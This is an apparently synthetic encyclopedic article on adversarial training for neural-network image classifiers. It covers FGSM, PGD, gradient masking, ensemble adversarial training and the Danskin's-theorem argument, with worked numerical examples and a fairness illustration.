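# Adversarial training for robustness, and its reuse for fairness, privacy and safe language models

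## Adversarial examples and the two-level training problem

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on the worst inputs an opponent could supply within stated limits, instead of on unaltered data. Researchers devised it to defend image classifiers, which can badly misclassify a picture after tiny, deliberate changes to it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method fast enough to use on neural networks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave it the form that most later work follows. Researchers have since applied that form to quite different problems, including lending models that depend on an applicant's sex and language models that help with dangerous requests.

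A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answers depend on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A neural network may have millions of them. A loss function scores each answer. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05 and a probability of 0.27 gives a loss of about 1.31. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training examples small.

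The training program adjusts the model's weights using gradients. A gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each adjustable number rises. The program holds the picture fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to raise the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), introduces attacks this way, as optimisation over the input instead of the weights.

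### The discovery, and why it was slow to use

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that very small alterations are enough to fool deep networks. One small network trained to read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset misread 2% of ordinary test digits and 100% of adversarial ones. When random noise of similar size was added instead, it misread only 2.2%. The network failed on changes in particular directions, which a deliberate search can find but random noise almost never hits. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on a different part of the data.

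Szegedy and colleagues picked a wrong label and looked for the picture nearest the original that the network would give that label. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that this problem can be very hard to solve directly, so they instead minimised c · ‖x − x′‖² plus the loss of the altered picture x′, measured against the wrong label. The constant c sets the penalty for moving away from the original x. If c is too large, the picture stays close to x and keeps its old label, and if c is too small, the label changes but with more distortion than necessary. The search was laborious because it had to try a series of values of c and, for each one, run L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that takes many gradient steps.

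Each search produces only one adversarial picture, so adversarial training must repeat the search across the training set, and again as the weights change, because an alteration that works against the current weights may not work after they are updated. Szegedy and colleagues trained small digit networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs and saw some benefit. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues judged that the computation needed for the search in the inner loop had made this approach impractical. They proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that takes a single step.

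### What the adversary may change

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a model misclassify an input. Most later researchers instead fix a set of permitted changes, called the perturbation set, and look for the most damaging change within it. For images, the common choice is the max-norm ball, which contains every change δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. If ε is 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, the adversary may move each colour value by at most 8 levels, but may move all of them at once, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 such values. The 2-norm ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the adversary can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

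Goodfellow and colleagues gave two reasons why a classifier should ignore these changes. The first is the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to one. On MNIST, they allowed changes of a quarter of the full range because people can still read the digits. This second reason matters more in practice. It makes the choice of perturbation set depend on the assumption that no permitted change alters the right answer, which is not tested anywhere in the mathematics.

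The max-norm ball also excludes many changes that don't affect what a person sees. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees leaves its content the same to a viewer but changes many pixel values by far more than ε. Robustness within one perturbation set does not guarantee robustness to changes outside it. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues list small rotations and shifts among the alternative sets, and the 2017 paper left better measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

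### The two-level problem

Ordinary training minimises average loss on data that nobody has tampered with. There is no adversary anywhere in that objective, and the lecture notes draw the natural conclusion that the fragility of the resulting models should not surprise anyone. The remedy is to put the adversary in:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

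The inner maximisation in the formula is the adversary's problem. For an input x with correct label y, and with the weights θ held fixed, the adversary looks for the change δ in the perturbation set S that makes the loss L largest. The outer minimisation is the learner's problem, which is to choose the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average over all the examples that the data source D might produce. The formula appealed to Mądry and colleagues because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no attack within S can succeed, including attacks that nobody has yet invented.

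A case small enough to solve by hand shows how the two levels interact. The picture is a single number, x = 1, with the correct label "cat", and the adversary can add −1, 0 or +1. Two candidate models each compute a score s and give "cat" the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a negative score means a wrong answer and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ). The score is 4x − 1 for the steep model and 0.5x + 1 for the flat one.

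| Change δ | Altered input | Steep model's score | Steep model's loss | Flat model's score | Flat model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| +1 | 2 | 7 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.13 |

On the unaltered input, the steep model has about a quarter of the flat model's loss, so ordinary training would choose it. The inner maximisation takes the largest entry in each loss column, 1.31 for the steep model and 0.31 for the flat one. The outer minimisation takes the smaller of these and chooses the flat model. The steep model is confident on the unaltered input because it has a large weight on x, but that weight also makes its loss rise sharply when the adversary changes x.

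Now suppose that the adversary tries only 0 and +1. The worst losses it finds are 0.05 for the steep model and 0.20 for the other, so adversarial training picks the steep model, even though that model gets the input wrong at −1. The guarantee holds only if the inner maximisation finds the true maximum.

With a neural network, nobody can list all the permitted changes in a table, so in practice the training program alternates between two steps. For each small batch of examples, it searches for damaging changes with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered examples. The lecture notes warn against confusing this with a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Adversarial training is more similar to data augmentation, the old practice of training on randomly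 shifted or rotated copies of each picture, but it uses the loss under the worst change instead of the average loss over random changes.

### Wald and robust optimisation

The min-max form is much older than neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1939 paper, Wald treated statistics as decision-making under uncertainty and proposed what the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) describes as minimising the maximum risk. A statistician does not know which probability distribution produced the data, so under Wald's rule they find each procedure's largest expected loss across the candidate distributions and choose the procedure for which that loss is smallest. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) proved theorems about two-person zero-sum games and used them to show that minimax solutions exist under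 fairly weak conditions. How much he owed to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games is disputed.

Engineers and operations researchers began planning for the worst case because the numbers they put into their models are often slightly wrong. *Solution of Robust Linear Optimization Problems* (2025) credits Soyster with the first worst-case model for linear optimisation, in the early 1970s. The field of robust optimisation grew quickly from the late 1990s. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) describes its method as dropping probabilities and requiring a solution that works for every value in a stated uncertainty set. This uncertainty set is the ancestor of the perturbation set.

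An example with investment portfolios built from 300 past returns on ten assets illustrates the trade-off. Portfolios optimised exactly for the recorded returns did best on those returns, though often by a small margin. When the returns were randomly shifted by up to 2%, at least one of the robust methods always did better than exact optimisation. As a rough rule, a larger uncertainty set gives more protection but lowers the expected return.

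One result in their survey, from El Ghaoui and Lebret, is very close to adversarial training. It concerns fitting a linear model by least squares when an adversary may corrupt the data by a total amount ρ. The worst-case error is exactly the ordinary fitting error plus ρ · √(‖w‖² + 1), where w holds the model's coefficients. This formula replaces the inner maximisation with a penalty on large coefficients, much as the hand-worked case would suggest. Deep networks generally have no such formula. Their loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks, and a search can stop on a low one. Much of the later work therefore concerns approximate searches, above all projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and returns to the perturbation set after each.

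### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and an attack finds a change that causes an error on 400 of those. Clean accuracy is then 90% and robust accuracy is 50%. The 400 failures are certain, but a better attack might also succeed on some of the other 500, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true worst-case figure.

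An attack's success depends partly on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Such an attacker can still use a substitute network to find harmful changes to inputs, which may also fool the target, as those of Szegedy and colleagues often fooled other networks. Mądry and colleagues reported that their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against black-box ones.

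The white-box figure is the better test of a defence, since secrecy about a model may not last, although NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical. Even an attacker with full knowledge of a model can miss the worst inputs, because some models have gradients that steer the search away from them. These models look more robust than they are, a failure known as gradient masking. The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed for that defence. According to the lecture notes, attackers have broken one improvised defence after another, often very quickly.

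### Two definitions of fairness

In work on fairness, the adversary may be a second network trained to predict an applicant's sex from a model's output, or an auditor that looks for a group with unusually high error rates. Neither has to change the input. Sex is an example of a protected attribute, a characteristic that should not drive the decision. Two definitions of success are common, and what the adversary looks for depends on which one is used. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, which for a loan means the same approval rate in every group. Equalised odds requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. For a loan, a false positive is an approved applicant who would default, and a false negative is a rejected applicant who would repay.

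| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Approved among those who would default | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Approved in all | 56 (56%) | 38 (38%) |

The bank satisfies equalised odds because its false positive and false negative rates are both 20% for women and for men. It fails demographic parity because its approval rate is 18 percentage points lower for men. To close the gap by lending to more men, it would have to approve another 18, of whom at most 6 would repay, and the false positive rate among men would rise to at least 37%. Whenever repayment rates differ between groups, any lender can meet both definitions only by approving good and bad risks at the same rate, which makes its decisions useless for predicting repayment.

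A claim that adversarial training has made a model robust, fair or private is therefore incomplete unless it states what the adversary may change or observe, and whether a real opponent could do the same. It also needs to state how close the search during training comes to the true worst case, and whether testers used only the attack that the model had trained against or a stronger one built to break it.

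## One-step training with the gradient sign, 2014 to 2017

Szegedy and colleagues had suspected that adversarial examples come from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. On this view, a network misclassifies images that fall in tiny pockets scattered through the space of possible images. The pockets would be so small that ordinary test images almost never land in one, but so numerous that nearly every image has one close by. Goodfellow and colleagues argued roughly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. This argument led them to FGSM.

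### Many small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and sums the products, written w · x. If an adversary adds a change η to the inputs, the sum changes by w · η. To raise the sum as far as the max-norm limit ε allows, the adversary adds ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each input with a negative weight. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the sum rises by εmn.

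An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. If the mean weight size is 0.05 and the adversary can change each pixel by up to 0.1, it can move the weighted sum by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. That can lower a logistic model's score from 2 to −1.92, which reduces the predicted probability from 88% to 13%. Random changes of the same size have far less effect because most of them cancel. If every weight has size 0.05 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the sum typically moves by only 0.1 × 0.05 × √784 = 0.14.

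Designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the attack direction, the network's class scores changed in almost straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. The linear view also explains why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, so moving an input in the same direction makes all of them less accurate. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

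Linearity and a large number of inputs are not sufficient to explain adversarial examples. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out that as the number of inputs grows, w · x grows along with the adversary's effect on it, so the adversary's share of the total need not grow. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, which gave the adversary over 50 times as many pixels to alter, but it still took about the same average change per pixel to make a linear classifier get 99% of the digits wrong. They also constructed an artificial image problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) keeps the idea that small effects add up, but traces them to interference between features when a network represents more features than it has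 dimensions.

### The fast gradient sign method

The attack itself does not depend on settling that dispute. It needs only the loss to be roughly linear over the short distance the adversary can travel. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Then

$$L(x+\eta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

Each term in the sum involves one pixel, so the adversary can maximise the terms separately, by moving every pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its own gradient entry:

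$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, so the predicted rise in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, FGSM caused a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, to misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with a mean confidence of 97.6% in its wrong predictions. With ε = 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, it caused a large photograph classifier to label a panda as a gibbon.

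For logistic regression, FGSM finds the true worst case. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model give label 1 the probability σ(w · x + b), where σ is the logistic function and b is a constant. The loss is ζ(−y(w · x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ). Since ζ always rises with its argument, the worst change is the one that makes y(w · η) as small as possible. That change is η = −εy sign(w), and it lowers y(w · x + b), called the margin, by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training of the model therefore minimises the average of

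$$\zeta\big(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y multiplying the whole bracket, which is correct only for y = 1. A logistic model that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error under this attack at ε = 0.25.

The ‖w‖₁ term resembles L1 weight decay, an old remedy for overfitting that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, but here the term is inside ζ. In the earlier model, where ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92, an example with a margin of 4 has an adversarial loss of about 0.65, but one with a margin of 10 has a loss of only 0.002. The penalty therefore nearly disappears once the model is correct by a wide margin, while weight decay adds the same amount in both cases. Weight decay also overestimates the damage an adversary can do to a deep network, because no single change to the input can do maximum damage to every unit at once. In the MNIST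 experiments, a weight decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundredth of the ε used for adversarial training, was large enough to keep the network's error on its own training data above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network learn but brought no benefit.

### Better accuracy as the first aim

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial loss:

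$$\tilde{J} = 0.5\,L(\theta, x, y) + 0.5\,L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\; y\big)$$

The equal weights were their first guess, and it worked well enough that they did not try others.

Much of "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014) presents adversarial training as a way to classify ordinary digits better. It lowered a maxout network's error on clean MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Without adversarial training, enlarging the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer made it overfit and raised its error to 1.14%. With adversarial training, and with the stopping point chosen by error on adversarial validation digits, the larger network averaged 0.782% over five runs. This was the lowest error reported until then for methods that ignore the arrangement of the pixels, although it was statistically indistinguishable from a rival method's 0.79%.

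Adversarial training also reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's mean confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise barely reduced this error. It was 86.2% after training with each pixel randomly moved up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since random noise rarely produces a hard example.

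### ImageNet and label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier, on 50 machines, replacing 16 of the 32 photographs in each batch with adversarial versions. They drew ε at random for each adversarial version, up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε.

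A network trained and tested with FGSM was more accurate under attack than without it, scoring 88.7% on FGSM examples at ε = 8 and 76.6% on clean photographs. "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" attributes this flaw in the attack to FGSM's use of the correct label to compute its gradient. The resulting pattern of small changes is simple and predictable, so a network that sees enough of these patterns can learn to infer the label from them. The paper calls this label leaking and reports that the 2014 MNIST network leaked labels too, though on only 79 of 10,000 test digits.

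Their remedy was a one-step attack that does not use the correct label and instead moves the picture towards the category to which the network assigns the lowest probability. With this least-likely attack, accuracy under attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% for an ordinary network to 73.9% for an adversarially trained one, with no sign of leaking. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%, whereas on MNIST it had risen. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training restrains a network much as weight decay does. That helps when a network overfits a small dataset, but ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their own training data. Goodfellow later observed in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the strongest defences tended to lower clean accuracy.

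The adversarially trained network did much worse against iterative attacks, which take many small steps. Under the iterative version of the least-likely attack at ε = 16, its accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. Kurakin and colleagues found a test of transfer somewhat reassuring. Only 13% of the iterative examples that fooled one copy of Inception v3 also fooled a second copy, compared with 56% of FGSM examples. An attacker without access to the weights would thus have to rely on one-step attacks, which the network seemed to resist.

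The explanation of label leaking was also incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported the same effect in networks whose training attacks never used the correct label. After one-step training, the gradients at the clean picture and the altered one could point in slightly opposite directions, so a step meant to raise the loss lowered it. In that case, the effect can occur without the network reading a hidden label.

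### How a model can defeat a one-step attacker

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, coined the term gradient masking for defences that leave an attacker without useful gradients. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, illustrated this with a classifier that stops reporting probabilities and reports only its top label. A tiny change to the picture then usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and gives FGSM no direction in which to change the picture. Every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and an attacker can find such pictures by training a substitute model that does have gradients.

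One-step adversarial training can produce a masked model unintentionally. Suppose the input is a single number, 0, which the adversary may move as far as −1 or +1. FGSM computes the slope of the loss at 0 and moves the input the full distance in the direction in which the loss is rising there.

| Model | Loss at −1 | Loss at 0 | Loss at +1 | Uphill direction at 0 | Loss FGSM finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
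| Before adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.50 | Right | 1.50 |
| Robust | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | Right | 0.08 |
| Masked | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1.50 | Left | 0.02 |

At first, FGSM jumps right to +1, where the loss is 1.50. Training can reduce the loss measured after the jump by lowering the loss at +1, which makes the model robust, or by bending the loss curve very slightly around 0 so that the slope at 0 changes sign. In the second case, FGSM jumps left, where the loss is 0.02. The loss at +1 is still 1.50, but training no longer measures it, so the masked model has an even lower training loss than the robust one.

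Goodfellow and colleagues noted in 2014 that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent does not account for how the attack will change when the weights change. The weight updates therefore do not directly optimize for gradient masking. But if the weights reach a masked state, the measured loss is low, and further training does little to move them out of it.

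Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack on the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. The attack reached on average 19% of the loss found by a strong iterative attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The average gradient was larger in the trained version than in the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), although Goodfellow and Papernot had supposed that adversarial training flattens the model and removes its gradient. The loss surface had become sharply curved close to each photograph, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away.

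Two cheap attacks confirmed it. The network misclassified 26.6% of photographs under the one-step attack computed from its own weights, but 36.3% when the altered photographs came from an undefended network of a different design. Since it got 22.0% of clean photographs wrong anyway, the borrowed attack did about three times as much damage as the direct one. The comfort that Kurakin and colleagues had drawn from their transfer test was therefore misplaced. (The 2014 MNIST network had already shown a faint version of this pattern, with 17.9% error on its own FGSM examples and 19.6% on borrowed ones.)

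The other attack uses half the allowance on a random step, to get away from the curved region, then computes a gradient and uses the rest on a step based on it. It raised the error to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random one raised it to 58.3%, so for this network a random first step worked better than one based on the gradient at the original photograph. In the one-number example, a random half-step to the right moves the input past the bend, where the slope points to +1 again.

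Training had also weakened the attack itself, rather than only teaching the network to recognise one-step examples. When Tramèr and colleagues computed such examples on the adversarially trained network and gave them to an undefended Inception v4, the examples caused 31.1% error, compared with 39.2% for examples computed on an ordinary Inception v3.

### Borrowing attacks from other models

Masking is possible because the same weights determine both how well the model classifies and how well the attack works. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the adversarial examples from other trained networks with frozen weights, because the model being trained cannot weaken an attack computed on another network's weights. For each batch, their program randomly chose either the current model or one of the frozen networks, used it to generate one-step examples, and replaced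 half the photographs with them.

They tested it with one-step and iterative attacks computed on three other networks that were not used in training. The last column below gives the error under the most damaging attack, at ε = 16 brightness levels.

| Network | Training | Clean error | Direct one-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
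| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

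Ensemble training looks worse than the earlier method under the direct one-step attack, but it is clearly better under transferred attacks. The gradients also became more informative. On the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, the one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the strong attack's loss, up from 7%. Adding a third frozen network helped little, which suggests that separating the attack from the model mattered more than variety. The new networks did no better than the old one against an adversary who had the weights and used an iterative attack.

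The Inception ResNet model ranked first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy on deliberately easy photographs. The organisers scored entries by average accuracy over all submitted attacks, which can hide a serious weakness. The eventual winner, a different defence, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from a team that randomly altered each image before passing it to the model that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

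Stronger transfer attacks soon weakened the defence. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) computed iterative attacks on a network trained against multi-step attacks. These cut the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. They reported 27.9% accuracy for their own defence when the attacker had the weights, but four months later *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced that to 0.1%. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that the best attack to date left their most robust ImageNet model with 22% accuracy. The attack in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) succeeded on 92.8% to 98.5% of attempts against adversarially trained ImageNet models.

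Researchers now use the ensemble-trained networks mainly as targets for new attacks, as in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025). In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) object to testing black-box attacks mostly on weak defences, because the conclusions do not carry over to more robust models.

Tramèr and colleagues had also tried training on their own random-start attack. On MNIST, the resulting network kept over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD. In a 2020 note, they acknowledged that others had since made such training work by tuning the step size and stopping early, and that training on multi-step attacks had superseded the ensemble method on ImageNet.

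## Training against projected gradient descent, 2017

One-step training failed because a network could distort the single gradient the attack relied on. Mądry and colleagues also trained on attacked images, but generated them with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. PGD starts away from the original image and takes further steps from there, so curvature in the loss near that image no longer hides adversarial examples farther away.

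### The algorithm, line by line

For each batch of training pictures, the program works through six lines:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the altered picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step α, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
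4. Return any pixel value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final altered pictures, and move the weights a small step against it.

Lines 2 to 4 amount to one formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

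On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let the adversary change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, using seven steps of 2. A pixel value of 100 could therefore move anywhere between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start raises it to 105. If the loss rises with brightness there, the first step takes the value to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection cuts it back to 108. It stays there until its gradient entry changes sign, which can happen because the other 3,071 values in the image have also moved. The next step then takes it down to 106. FGSM takes only one step, so it cannot correct a pixel's direction in this way.

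Using only the sign of the gradient makes the step size easier to choose, since every pixel moves by α however steep the loss is. The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading because the method increases the loss, so it is descent only on the negative of the loss. Cevher (2023), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, calls the usual name incorrect.

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked pictures, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked ones. They ran one search per picture on each pass through the data. They thought that running several searches from different starts would not help, because each picture gets a new random start on every pass.

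Ordinary training needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient for each weight update. Each inner step also needs one of each. Seven inner steps and one weight update therefore take eight forward and eight backward passes, about eight times the computation of ordinary training and four times that of training with FGSM. On MNIST, the search took 40 steps, which raises the computation to about 41 times that of ordinary training. The steps also have to run one after another, because each starts from the picture produced by the previous step.

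### Differentiating a worst case

Line 6 treats the altered picture as fixed data, even though the worst change to the picture depends on the weights and may differ once they are updated. This needs a justification because the aim of training is to lower the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, explains when that is legitimate. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss with weights θ and change δ, and φ(θ) for the largest value of g over the perturbation set S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that g is differentiable in θ, and that its gradient varies continuously with both θ and δ. Then the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h is

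$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h \cdot \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta)$$

where S*(θ) is the set of all changes that attain the maximum. If there is only one, φ has an ordinary gradient, and it equals the gradient of g with δ held at that worst change.

As an example, let the worst-case loss be the largest value of (θ + δ)² for δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 2, the worst change is δ = 1, which gives a loss of 9. Holding δ at 1 and differentiating with respect to θ gives a slope of 2(θ + δ) = 6. This matches the slope at θ = 2 of the full worst-case loss, (|θ| + 1)². At the unaltered input, where δ = 0, the slope is only 4. If θ falls from 2 to 1.9, the worst-case loss falls by 0.59, from 9 to 8.41, close to the drop of 0.6 that a slope of 6 predicts.

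The adversary's adjustment drops out here because the worst δ stays at the edge of its range. In other problems the worst δ lies inside the range and moves, but the loss there is flat in δ, so a small movement doesn't change the loss to first order.

### The error in the corollary

At θ = 0 the worst case is no longer unique, since δ = 1 and δ = −1 both give a loss of 1. The gradient at δ = 1 is 2, so if training uses δ = 1, a gradient descent step lowers θ, say to −0.1. The loss at δ = 1 then falls to 0.81, but the loss at δ = −1 rises to 1.21, so the worst-case loss has gone up.

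Mądry and colleagues had stated as a corollary of the theorem that stepping against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss if the gradient isn't zero. They correctly proved that a step *along* the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concluded that a step the other way must lower it. That inference works for a smooth function but fails at a kink, where the function can rise in both directions. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample and shows that no learning rate fixes the problem.

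In the one-weight case the mistake is harmless, because θ = 0 is already the best value. With two weights, it can happen at values that are not the best. Suppose that changes A and B to a picture tie for the worst, each with a loss of 1, and that the gradients with respect to the two weights are (3, 1) under A and (−3, 1) under B. With a step size of 0.01, a step against A's gradient lowers the loss under A to 0.90 but raises the loss under B to 1.08. A step of the same size against the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers both losses to 0.99.

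Latorre and colleagues based their alternative, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi collects several adversarial examples for the current weights and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that gives the steepest descent.

Whether the error matters in practice depends partly on how often ties occur. Exact ties should be rare in a large network, but near-ties behave almost the same way once the learner takes realistically sized steps, and they seem to be common. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher showed that searches from different starting points end at clearly different changes to the same picture, with similar losses.

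DDi has so far improved little on PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi raised robustness faster early in training, and more steadily, in networks with smooth units and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each unit's output using the average and spread over the batch). PGD training still did better in networks with batch normalisation and the usual kinked units, and they knew of no theory explaining why. Cevher, a co-author, told his students that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

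The example with two weights suggests one reason. After the bad step, B is the worst change, so the next search will probably find it. A step against B's gradient then brings both losses to 0.98, the same as after two steps along the average. This may not fully explain what happens in a real network, but it shows that a method can make progress even if some of its steps go in the wrong direction.

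### Kinks and imperfect searches

Two further assumptions of the theorem fail for real networks. The first is smoothness. Most networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their slope jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues replied that the weights at which this causes trouble make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weights, so training will never land on them. That answers the mathematical objection but doesn't show that the jumps are harmless, since the gradient can exist at every step of training and still change abruptly between steps. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues reported that ReLUs significantly weaken adversarial training because they are not smooth, and proposed replacing them with smooth approximations.

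More seriously, the theorem requires a true maximiser, and PGD finds only an approximate one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) extends the theorem to networks with kinks but still needs at least one optimal solution of the inner problem. It also gives a case where a wrong solution produces a gradient of zero, which stops learning. Mądry and colleagues offered a partial defence. Any local maximum is the highest point in some smaller set around it, so the theorem applies within that set. Training then makes progress against an adversary confined to the smaller set, but the argument doesn't show that it makes progress against a worse change elsewhere in S.

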